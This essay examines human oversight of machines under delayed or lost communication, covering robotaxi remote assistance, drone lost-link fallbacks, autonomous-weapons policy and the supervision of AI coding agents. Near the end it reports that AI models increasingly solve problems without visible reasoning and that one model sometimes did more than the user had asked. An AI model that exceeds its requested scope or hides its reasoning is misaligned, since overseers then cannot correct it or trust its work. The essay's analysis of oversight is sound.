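| Tesla | – | – |
| Waymo | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |

Markey's office considers the range of delays a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Most of these companies' assistants give advice rather than drive, so the 300-millisecond figure is a poor guide to their safety.

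*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the file in which Markey's office published the companies' replies, beginning with Aurora's. Waymo says in its reply that advice arrives, on average, "a matter of seconds" after a car requests it, including transmission and the assistant's work. Using assistants in the Philippines instead of the US adds about 0.2 seconds to the round trip. That makes the information about 6 per cent older if the assistant thinks for 3 seconds, but it would be 40 per cent older for a remote driver with a 0.2-second reaction time.

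The driving figure is more relevant to Tesla, whose operators can steer a car directly as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. With the delays in the table on remote driving, a car moving at 10 miles per hour would travel about 3 metres before a correction reached it. Tesla says its system checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands, but it did not disclose the system's delay.

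The companies also argue that old advice does little harm because the car keeps driving itself and checks each suggestion against what it currently senses. Zoox says its cars will not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the assistant saw outdated information. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and it blocks expired commands. Waymo describes a car that waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Motional says its cars usually ask for help when stopped or moving very slowly.

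Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an assistant answers. Each exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to a pool to await a request from any car. This spares assistants the long, dull watch that Mackworth studied, but they may know nothing about a drive until a request arrives, and they then have to understand the scene from whatever the car shows them.

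### The school bus in Austin

An incident in Texas on 12 January 2026 tested the companies' claim that their cars ignore unsafe advice. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident.

Just before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

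The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) includes a report that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question. The NTSB's account gives the order of events but not that explanation.

Markey's office suggested that a slow connection may have given the assistant outdated information. The NTSB does not report the network delay or the assistant's response time. But the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question, and another vehicle passed before the answer came, so a few hundred milliseconds of network delay is an unlikely cause. Markey's office also questioned whether the assistant had a US driving licence. Waymo accepts foreign licences from its overseas assistants, but this one worked in Michigan. A mistake by the assistant or a poor view of the bus seems more likely, though the NTSB has not yet determined the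 probable cause.

The car's acceptance of the answer is a separate problem. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors show a cyclist there, because it has better information than the assistant about what is in the path. But the car in this case asked about the bus because it was unsure how to interpret what it saw, so it had much less basis for rejecting the answer. Checking for obstacles might not have helped either, since the lane past a stopped bus can be clear until a child steps into it. The companies' safeguard therefore works better against outdated advice than against a wrong interpretation.

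The wording of the question may have made the error harder to catch. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. If the car had sent two separate questions, it could have compared each answer with what it had detected. It might have detected a school bus with high confidence and been uncertain only about the signals. In that case, an answer of "not a school bus" would have been a reason to stay stopped and ask again.

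In January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company's wider record, saying that none of the school-bus incidents under investigation had caused a collision and that the company was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Peña mentioned more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, against at least two dozen by Waymo cars at that point. But human drivers also meet far more school buses, so a fair comparison has to account for encounters as well as violations.

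The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA said most of the school bus incidents had happened after Waymo reported fixing the software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

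### Why the decision has to be visible too

The software fault behind many of the earlier incidents shows why Blaha wants a tightly coupled machine to pass on its decisions as well as its actions. Waymo described the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they might be in its way, and drove on to clear the road.

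Someone watching only the car's actions would have seen it stop for the bus and had no reason to object. The words "I am blocking this bus and will move" would have exposed the mistake while the car was still stationary. (Waymo's assistants do not watch its cars continuously, so this person is hypothetical.)

The warning has to come early enough for an objection to reach the car before it moves. With the delays in the remote-advice example, an objection takes 3.5 seconds to arrive. If the car announces its decision 5 seconds before moving, the objection arrives with 1.5 seconds to spare. If the watcher objects only when they see the car move, and the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it will have gone about 12 metres by the time the objection arrives.

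A car makes too many decisions to announce them all. The National Academies committee points out that greater transparency helps only once a person is paying attention to the machine. It makes sense to get the person's attention first, and then to announce mainly the decisions that would be hard to reverse or that end a safe stop.

The machine also needs to pass on a readable account of its decision, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that AI models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

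## What happens when the link is jammed or lost

If a machine misreads its operator, the operator can correct it while the two are in contact, but the correction may never arrive over a contested link, which an adversary may jam, intercept or cut. In Blaha's example of drones in contested airspace, the crew and the aircraft may exchange few messages until they can safely come back together.

Human teams can often keep working together when they lose contact. Boyd thought that people who have repeatedly been through the same experiences form similar pictures of a situation, and so can coordinate without saying much. A machine has no such history with its crew, so designers have to decide its fallback behaviour, which is what it does when the link is down or no human answers.

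### One flight and four fallbacks

A machine that loses contact can stop, return, keep following its last order or make a new decision. Suppose an unarmed surveillance aircraft loses its link at 10:00. Its orders are to photograph one bridge at 10:15 and another, in a narrow valley, at 10:30. It has 90 minutes of fuel and is 30 minutes from home. At 10:10 the operator learns that a rescue helicopter will fly through the valley between 10:25 and 10:45. The operator would cancel the second photograph but cannot send the order.

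If the fallback is to stop, the aircraft circles where it is, since a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stand still. It stays out of the valley but takes no pictures. It has 15 minutes of fuel in reserve, so it can circle until 10:45 before it has to go home. A Mars rover out of contact can wait, but an aircraft uses up fuel while it circles.

If the aircraft returns, it may leave the jammed area after about ten minutes, and the operator can then cancel the valley part of the flight. But the flight brings back no pictures, and an adversary who can jam a small area can turn back every aircraft that enters it.

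If the aircraft continues, it photographs the first bridge and then flies into the valley where the helicopter is. The order was reasonable when the operator gave it, and the aircraft can't detect anything that shows the order has become dangerous.

If the aircraft makes a new decision, the result depends on the goals its designers set. It might climb to find a signal, or photograph the first bridge and skip the second. But it has no information about the helicopter, so if its only goal is to take pictures, it will fly into the valley too.

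The operator can now help only by warning the helicopter's crew, which works best if the operator knows where the aircraft will be. An aircraft that continues its last order will be in the valley at 10:30, and one that returns will be on a known route home. An aircraft that makes a new decision could be anywhere it can reach, which makes it harder for people to plan around.

A better fallback can combine these options by giving each order an expiry time, like the time limits on the sorting arm's commands. Let *V* be the value of carrying out an order that is still good, *L* the loss from carrying out one that the operator would have withdrawn, and *q* the chance that the operator would have withdrawn it by now. Continuing is better than skipping the order when:

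(1 − *q*) × *V* > *q* × *L*

This is the same as requiring *q* to be less than *V*/(*V* + *L*). Suppose each photograph is worth 10. A needless trip to the first bridge loses 30, while a trip into the valley at the wrong time loses 990 because of the possible collision. The limits on *q* are then 25 per cent for the first bridge and 1 per cent for the second.

If *q* rises by one percentage point every ten minutes, it is only 1.5 per cent when the aircraft reaches the first bridge, so the aircraft should photograph the bridge. The order to enter the valley expires at 10:10. By 10:30, *q* is 3 per cent, and flying in would be worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 990, or −20. After taking the picture, the aircraft should therefore head back towards a place where it can receive its operator's signals. It can decide this without knowing about the helicopter if it has a reasonable estimate of how quickly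 such orders go out of date and how much harm an outdated one can do.

### Lost-link procedures

Civil aviation authorities mostly want a drone that loses its link to behave predictably. In the United States, a large drone that loses its control link can set its transponder to code 7400 to signal the loss to air traffic controllers. Its operator also gives controllers the route it will follow, so they can keep other aircraft clear.

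The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires many smaller drones to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link. If that fails, the drone must end its flight in a way that reduces the effect on people on the ground and in other aircraft. Returning home is a common method, but it works poorly if a building is in the way or the drone has also lost satellite positioning.

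Large military drones commonly carry a route to fly if the link fails, often to a point where they can circle while the crew tries to reconnect. The route helps only if the software follows it. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test in Maryland and should have returned to its airfield. A software fault prevented this, and the helicopter flew about 23 miles, into restricted airspace around Washington, before operators regained control and landed it. Designers therefore have to test a fallback as thoroughly as normal flight, even though crews seldom need it.

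Driverless cars have a different fallback, which the standards body SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition". This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, a car that asks the driver to take over and gets no response must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it starts slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on.

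A self-driving car can keep driving when its network connection drops. If it reaches a situation it cannot handle on its own, it can then pull over to avoid the kind of blockage that Waymo's cars caused during the San Francisco power cut.

But a fallback such as pulling over can be the wrong choice when the machine misjudges its situation. In October 2023 another vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. The car had misjudged the collision and followed a fallback that would have suited many others.

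### Tests with very few messages

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested robots over a poor link at the finals of its Robotics Challenge in June 2015. Twenty-three teams sent robots through a mock disaster site in California, with an hour for eight tasks: driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall, doing a surprise task, crossing rubble or clearing debris, and climbing stairs.

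The operators had a good connection while the robot was outside. Once it went through the door, DARPA left them a continuous but slow link of 9,600 bits per second. A fast link of 300 million bits per second, from the robot to its operators, came on for about a second at a time, with gaps of up to 30 seconds. A 100-kilobyte picture would have taken 83 seconds to send over the slow link. A one-second burst on the fast link could carry 375 of them.

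This made it impractical to steer a robot's hand by watching live video. Many teams used the slow link for small messages, such as joint angles and short commands, and saved pictures and three-dimensional scans for the bursts. An operator could lay a computer model of the valve over the latest scan, let the robot's software work out how to reach it, and preview the movement before approving it. The arrangement resembles teleprogramming, since a person identifies the object and the machine works out the detailed motion.

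Three teams completed all eight tasks. KAIST, from South Korea, won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. IHMC Robotics, from Florida, took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue took 55 minutes and 15 seconds. Their success shows that a person and a robot can do varied physical work through short, irregular exchanges.

The DARPA Robotics Challenge is weaker evidence about how best to divide the work between operator and robot, because the robots' bodies differed so much. KAIST's robot could kneel and roll on wheels, and Tartan Rescue's had tracks, while many of the walking robots fell over. DARPA also never cut the slow link, so an operator could always send a short command. The valve stayed where it was during each gap in the fast link, and nobody was trying to mislead the robot.

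DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) dealt with conditions more like those in Blaha's example. Its software was meant to let one person command a group of aircraft that share information and divide tasks among themselves. In tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, announced in November 2018, up to six real drones flew with up to 24 simulated ones against a simulated air defence system.

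In DARPA's tests, a human mission commander gave a group of aircraft its objectives and supervised it at first. DARPA then degraded or denied communications and satellite positioning, and unexpected threats appeared. The aircraft kept the commander's plan and adapted it among themselves without live direction. DARPA reported that they met their objectives, but its announcement gave no success rates and no comparison with aircraft that turned back. The tests show that such a group can work, but not how often it would do something its commander would have stopped.

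CODE's aircraft had to keep the commander's intent as well as a list of actions. If a listed action becomes impossible, the group can use the intent to find another way to the same end. But intent, like an order, can go out of date, and the aircraft's ability to overcome obstacles will then help them carry out an objective their commander no longer wants.

*Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2023) compares ways to coordinate a fighter aircraft with surveillance drones that fly ahead of it. Its ratings are based on workshops with military officers. If the crew fixes each side's role in advance, the team needs less feedback during the mission. Fixed roles suit a simple, stable situation, but planners have to foresee who should do what, which becomes laborious and unreliable when many threats appear or change quickly.

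When enemy aircraft kept appearing, the study rated coordination as medium with fixed roles and high with mixed initiative. But mixed initiative depends on more exchanges between the pilot and the drones, so a jammer is likely to remove this feedback in the missions where the team needs it most. Stensrud and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example with "playbooks" of agreed manoeuvres that make a flexible team more predictable. They call their ratings preliminary and say coordination in contested environments needs more study.

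### A cable or a drone that finishes alone

Many of the small drones used in the war in Ukraine send live video by radio to a pilot, who steers each one to its target. This tight coupling fails when the pilot loses the picture or the drone stops receiving commands. The war has led to two ways of dealing with jamming.

One answer to jamming is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot keeps a clear picture and can call off the attack until the last moment. The other answer is to let the drone finish the approach itself. The pilot chooses a target on the screen while the link still works, and software then tracks the target and steers the drone towards it if the radio fails.

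| | Fibre-optic cable | Self-guided final approach |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Limited by the reel, commonly 10 to 20 kilometres in 2025, with longer reels available | Limited by the battery and by how far the pilot's radio works before the final approach |
| Cost | The reel adds cost and weight to every drone, leaving less room for battery or cargo | Each drone needs a small computer, and the software needs development and testing |
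| Main weakness | The cable can snag or break | The software can lose the target or follow the wrong object |
| Human control | Continuous while the cable is intact | Ends when the link fails |

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that self-guidance could raise the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints, a pilot would need an average of 6.7 drones to reach one target without self-guidance and 1.3 with it. A guidance computer that raised the price of each drone by half would still save several times its cost.

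That figure does not come from a controlled comparison with cable-guided drones. It counts arrivals, so it doesn't measure how often a pilot would have called off an attack after the link failed. Suppose a pilot selects a truck, and two seconds after the radio cuts out, a second camera shows civilians climbing down from the back. With a cable, the pilot could still turn the drone away, but a self-guided drone continues towards the truck because the truck still looks like the one the pilot selected.

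The cable is most useful when a person can notice something during the approach that the software would miss. Continuous control adds less if the target is unmistakable and the approach lasts only a few seconds, since the pilot would have little time to change their mind. Each drone on a cable also needs its own pilot throughout the flight, so an army with many drones and few pilots has a reason to prefer self-guidance even without jamming.

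Designers can combine a cable with self-guidance, using self-guidance as the fallback if the cable breaks. As with radio, they must then choose whether a drone that loses its link should abort or continue. Aborting wastes some flights, while continuing may complete an attack that the pilot would have stopped.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its 2012 edition set a rule for uncrewed vehicles carrying "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. If communications failed or became degraded, such a weapon was not to choose and attack a target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

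Under that rule, a self-guided drone could continue towards the truck its pilot had selected, but it could not pick another truck if it lost the first. The rule prevents the machine from replacing the person's choice of target, but the machine could still act on a choice the person would have withdrawn, which is the problem in both the truck and valley examples.

The directive also allowed human-supervised weapons to select their own targets, other than people, when defending crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Relaxing the requirement for a human choice is sensible here because an incoming missile leaves almost no time to wait for an answer and is easier to identify than a person's intentions.

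The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, whose January 2023 edition replaced the 2012 one, applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets without a person. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) contradicts several news reports on this point, and adds that such weapons are thought to be useful where communications are degraded or denied.

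The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, required the Secretary of War to update the directive again within 90 days and review it every year. According to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, the government had not published the update by late September. The wording about lost communications could therefore change again, and the 2012 clause should not be taken as current policy.

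Definitions will matter in the update. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. One drone can move between these categories during a flight, and a label that describes only its normal operation would miss the change. The drone is supervised while its pilot is watching. After the link fails, it pursues a target that somebody selected earlier, and if its software is then allowed to choose a different target, it has become autonomous.

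US military doctrine is moving towards less human participation. Bloomberg reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* that the Pentagon approved new targeting principles in April 2026, under which AI would start actions while people monitor them. According to the document, the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the document describes the future and the official was describing the present, but the official did not say which decisions would count as critical when nobody can communicate with the weapon.

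### What it means for a person to be involved

In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

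The effect of jamming depends on whether a person must approve only the start of an operation or each attack. If a person approves only the start, jamming the link afterwards does not stop the operation, but it does prevent anyone from withdrawing approval. If a person must approve each attack, a jammer can stop the attacks by breaking the link. If the link were down 80 per cent of the time, the weapons could not attack for 80 per cent of the time, however many operators were available.

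Commanders therefore have a reason to let a weapon act alone when the link fails. If they do, an adversary can remove the person from the decision by jamming the link, perhaps when both sides most need somebody to notice a mistake. The adversary may not intend this, since jamming meant to protect one convoy could end human control of weapons across a whole area.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US research institute, told VOA that governments need to define which decisions must stay with humans, because commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A link failure adds to that pressure, and an officer will find it hard to work out a careful rule while choosing between losing every drone in the air and letting them continue.

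International rules on autonomous weapons are not close to being agreed. On the last day of talks in Geneva in September 2026, US and Russian diplomats pushed to delete several safeguards from a draft text, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tan. One required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack, and others required weapons to work predictably and reliably. The predictability requirement is especially relevant to lost links because it would limit what a weapon may do when nobody can correct it.

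In November the countries agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest.

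A rule on human involvement can limit what jamming achieves by setting separate requirements for different actions. A drone that loses its link could still navigate, avoid other aircraft, return home and perhaps defend its base against missiles, but its permission to attack anything else would expire. Jamming would then stop some attacks, and commanders would have to accept that loss. If the drone could keep attacking without a link, nobody could call off those attacks, and the people most likely to be harmed would not be the ones who chose the rule.

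## Whether the task can be specified before the machine starts

A drone that has lost its link must work from instructions its operator gave it beforehand. Many machines with a working link operate the same way because their users prefer to hand over a job and come back for the result. This works if users can say in advance what they want. If they discover what they want only by seeing partial results, as Licklider expected of many problems, they have to guide the machine as it works.

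Programmers have faced this choice twice. In the 1960s they began to move from batch processing to interactive terminals, and since about 2025 they have had AI agents that can work on a program either under supervision or alone.

### Terminals against batch processing

Under batch processing, a programmer handed in a program and the computer ran it when its turn came. The results arrived hours later, often with an error to fix before rejoining the queue. Under time-sharing, the programmer typed at a terminal and got a reply almost at once. Critics thought this would make programmers careless, because they would run half-checked programs instead of reading them through at their desks. Supporters replied that time-sharing would save enough of the programmers' time to cover the extra cost of the computer.

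*Time-Sharing Versus Batch Processing* (AFIPS conference proceedings, 1968), by Harold Sackman of the System Development Corporation, reviewed the first five experiments comparing the two. The table shows four of them. The last column gives the time people spent under time-sharing as a percentage of the time they spent under batch processing.

| People | Task | Wait for batch results | Human time with time-sharing |
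|---|---|---|---|
| 12 experienced programmers | Debug an algebra program and a maze program | 2 hours | 62% |
| 9 trainees | Debug a sorting program and a cube puzzle | Usually minutes | 52% |
| 4 students | Write four programs | Not given | 207% |
| 60 students | Run a simulated building firm | 6 hours by day, 10 overnight | 80% |

*Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, describes the first two experiments, which took place at Sackman's company. Each experienced programmer debugged one of two programs at a terminal and the other under simulated batch processing, in which a staff member ran the program from written instructions. Debugging averaged 19.3 hours at the terminal and 31.2 hours with batch processing. But these figures include the two-hour waits for batch results, so six waits would account for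 the whole difference. Sackman and his colleagues thought the terminal's advantage might disappear as the wait approached zero.

Their trainees' results suggest otherwise. In the batch version, trainees had to log out after every run and wait for a free terminal, usually for a few minutes. They needed 9.6 hours, compared with 5.0 in the interactive version, and the waits were too short to explain the gap. Sackman and colleagues suggested that programmers who work without a break don't have to "warm up" and remember the problem again. However, the trainees used a language designed for time-sharing in both versions, which probably put batch processing at a disadvantage.

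The four students in the third row, from Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig's *An Experimental Comparison of Time Sharing and Batch Processing* (1967), got the opposite result. With time-sharing they finished in 29.5 days instead of 46, but they spent twice as much of their own time and compiled their programs 118 times instead of 49. The total cost was 47 per cent higher. These students had learned to program with batch processing and kept their old habits at the terminal, which may explain their results.

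The fifth experiment had no interactive terminals. Lyle Smith, in *A Comparison of Batch Processing and Instant Turnaround* (1967), gave 127 Stanford students their batch results either within minutes or after the usual wait of hours. With quick results they finished in 3.0 days instead of 3.7, although they spent slightly longer preparing their programs. Some of the benefit of time-sharing may therefore have come from fast results alone. The students also earned bonus points for using few runs, which gave them a reason not to take full advantage of the faster service.

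Across all five experiments, Sackman calculated a median advantage of 1.2 to 1 for time-sharing in human time and 1.4 to 1 for batch processing in computer time. He did not claim that either figure was stable. The human-time figure also appears to count Smith's elapsed days as if they were hours of work.

### Large differences between programmers

Individuals differed far more than the two systems did. Among the experienced programmers, the slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. That comparison mixes people who used terminals with people who used batch processing. Within a single condition, the largest ratio for debugging time was 14 to 1, still much larger than the average difference of 1.6 to 1 between the conditions.

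The experiment had so few people, and their results varied so widely, that one unusually slow programmer could change the averages considerably. Each person worked under both conditions, which helped, but on a different program each time, and the algebra program was much harder than the maze. The computer scientist Butler Lampson objected in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* that an earlier report on this experiment had failed to consider what its numbers meant.

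The programming tasks also had fixed goals. The programmers knew before they started that a maze program had to find the path. These experiments therefore test how quickly people find their mistakes, and reveal little about what happens when people are still working out what they want.

Gold's experiment with 60 MIT students comes closer to that question. The students ran a small building firm in a simulated market that rose and fell, and had to devise rules to maximize its profit. There was no single right answer, and each result could suggest a different rule to try. Students using time-sharing averaged $1,404 in profit and took 15.5 hours, compared with $1,215 and 19.3 hours for those using batch processing. Their written reports also showed a better understanding of the problem. They used nearly six times as much computer time, partly because they did extra editing at the terminal, but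 the overall cost was about the same.

This is the best evidence from the period for tight coupling when the goal is open-ended. It comes from one experiment on one business game, but that experiment measured how good the results were, whereas the others mostly measured how long people took to reach a working program.

### Three ways to work with an AI that writes code

AI coding tools differ in how long they work before a person sees the result. Line completion suggests the next few words or lines while the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion immediately. An interactive agent takes an instruction, searches the program, edits files and runs tests while the user watches and can answer its questions or stop it. A background agent takes a whole task and returns finished work, usually as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody can review before adding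 it to the main program.

The company Cognition sells all three kinds. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, October 2025) described a range of waiting times that the company thought its products should avoid, the "Semi-Async Valley of Death". Graphcoder's *Bridging the semi-async valley of death* credits the term to swyx, one of Pan's co-authors, and explains that users keep concentrating if an agent answers within five seconds, and can leave and do something else if it takes several minutes or more. A wait between the two is too long to hold their attention but too short for them to start another task, so they sit watching the screen.

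Cognition roughly estimates that the chance of breaking a user's concentration grows by 10 per cent with every second of waiting. If this means that each second carries a one-in-ten risk, 59 per cent of users would still be concentrating after 5 seconds, 35 per cent after 10 and 4 per cent after 30. Pan and colleagues call their five-second target arbitrary and acknowledge that people wait more patiently for some requests than for others, so the true figures probably depend on the task.

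One way out of the valley is to make the agent faster. Pan and colleagues found that agents often spent more than 60 per cent of their first turn looking for the relevant code. They trained a small model to finish searching in at most four rounds, with eight searches at once in each, where an ordinary agent might need 10 to 20 rounds. With this model's help, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved as many test problems as before in considerably less time.

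Speed can also reduce quality. In *Introducing SWE-Check*, Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find bugs in a programmer's latest changes. They recorded how long users of an early version waited before switching to something else, and penalised slow answers according to the share of users who would have left by then. When they applied the penalty from the start, the model tended to learn shallow analysis that missed real bugs, so they trained it for accuracy first and speed second. The finished model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on bugs like those in its training data, but scored 0.29 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) on bugs from Cognition's own code.

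The other option is to let the agent work long enough that the user can do something else. This depends on the user giving it enough information at the start.

### What happened when people let agents run

Thinking Machines Lab cited Claude Mythos Preview as too slow for some interactive users but better in long autonomous runs. The passage it cited comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Early testers said it was the first model they could leave alone on tasks lasting many hours. They advised users to describe the task and how to verify progress, then come back later.

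That advice assumes that the user can describe the task and knows what success looks like. The system card gives an example from Anthropic's London reliability team, which had to set up a model in a system that its engineers did not know well. The engineers knew what result they wanted but not how to reach it, and Mythos Preview worked through the errors one at a time. It did less well on production faults, where it often mistook correlation for causation and held on to its first explanation. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not yet be left alone with that work.

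These are mostly the impressions of Anthropic's own staff, with some outside evaluation, and users' impressions of coding tools can be wrong. In early 2025, the research organisation METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had saved them time. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown may not apply to later models. The developers' mistaken belief is still a reason to want measurements as well as testers' opinions.

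The complaint that Mythos Preview was too slow is also weak evidence about whether users needed to steer it. A faster model of equal ability might have been just as useful with a person at the keyboard.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a much larger group of users working with somewhat older models. It looks at Claude Code, the company's coding agent, over several model releases around the time of Claude Opus 4.5. The median turn, from when the agent started working to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds, well inside Cognition's valley. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

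By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. New users may also have less need to interrupt, because approving each step gives them a chance to stop a mistake before it happens.

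The reasons for stopping show how complete the original instructions were. When users interrupted, 32 per cent of the time it was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and only 5 per cent of the time to change the requirements. When the agent stopped by itself, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases and clarifying a vague or incomplete request in another 13 per cent. (Claude sorted the reasons into categories, so the percentages depend on its judgement.)

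Users seldom announced a new goal halfway through a task, but they had often left part of the original goal unstated. Many people may not know which of two designs they prefer until an agent shows them both. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not have asked at the right moments.

More capable models seem to need less of this help. Between August and December 2025, the success rate of Anthropic staff on their hardest Claude Code tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff were also gaining experience, so improvements in the model explain only part of the change.

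### When to check a 40-minute job

An example with invented numbers shows how often a person should check on an agent. The agent needs 40 minutes for a job and may have misunderstood the request from the start. Each check takes 5 minutes, including the time the person needs to stop other work and recall the job, and the agent waits in the meantime. If the person finds a misunderstanding, they correct it and the agent starts again.

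The table gives the average number of minutes until the person has a result they accept.

| Chance of misunderstanding | One check, at the end | A check every 10 minutes | One check after 10 minutes and one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.5 | 61.5 | 51.5 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 64.5 | 54.5 |
| 60% | 72 | 69 | 59 |

If the chance of a misunderstanding is 30 per cent, checking only at the end takes 45 minutes, or 90 if the work has to be redone. Checking every 10 minutes adds three 5-minute interruptions. It cuts the work lost to a misunderstanding from 40 minutes to 10, which saves an average of only 9 minutes. The regular checks would be worthwhile only if each took less than 3 minutes.

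A single early check does better because it catches the same misunderstanding while adding a third as much time as regular checks. It stops being worthwhile when the chance of misunderstanding falls below one in six, so a better model can make it sensible to leave the agent alone. A developer with plenty of other work may care more about their own time than about when the job finishes. At a 30 per cent chance of misunderstanding, checking only at the end takes 6.5 minutes of the developer's time on average, compared with 11.5 for the plan with one early check and 21.5 for regular checks.

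The early check is much less useful if the goal develops during the work. Suppose the same 30 per cent risk is spread evenly over the four ten-minute stretches, and the agent must redo everything from the start of the stretch in which it went wrong. The early check then catches only a quarter of the problems and saves 2.25 minutes on average, less than the 5 minutes it takes. Regular checks save 4.5 minutes but add 15 minutes of interruptions, so they would save time overall only if each took less than 1.5 minutes.

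Someone following the work may be able to check it in that time, but someone returning from another task probably can't. For an open-ended job, it is therefore better to stay with the agent throughout, provided that it responds quickly enough to hold the person's attention. A wait of a minute or two drives people to other work, and each later check then takes longer.

An agent could also decide for itself when to ask, as Claude Code does when it offers a choice of approaches. This would be better than asking at fixed intervals if the agent recognised when it was uncertain, but an agent that has confidently misunderstood the request has no reason to ask.

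### The queue for review

Delegating a job saves a person time only if they can check the result quickly. Several engineers who used Claude Mythos Preview told Anthropic that the bottleneck had moved from the model to their own ability to verify its work and steer agents. The model made fewer obvious mistakes than its predecessors, but those that remained could be subtler and take longer to find. It sometimes did more than the user had asked, and its notes tended to mention details a reader would not know.

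A longer final review makes the early check in the example more valuable, because the person avoids reviewing a complete piece of work that answers the wrong request. At a 30 per cent chance of misunderstanding, the plan with one early check finishes 4 minutes sooner than the plan with none if the final review takes 5 minutes, and 8.5 minutes sooner if it takes 20.

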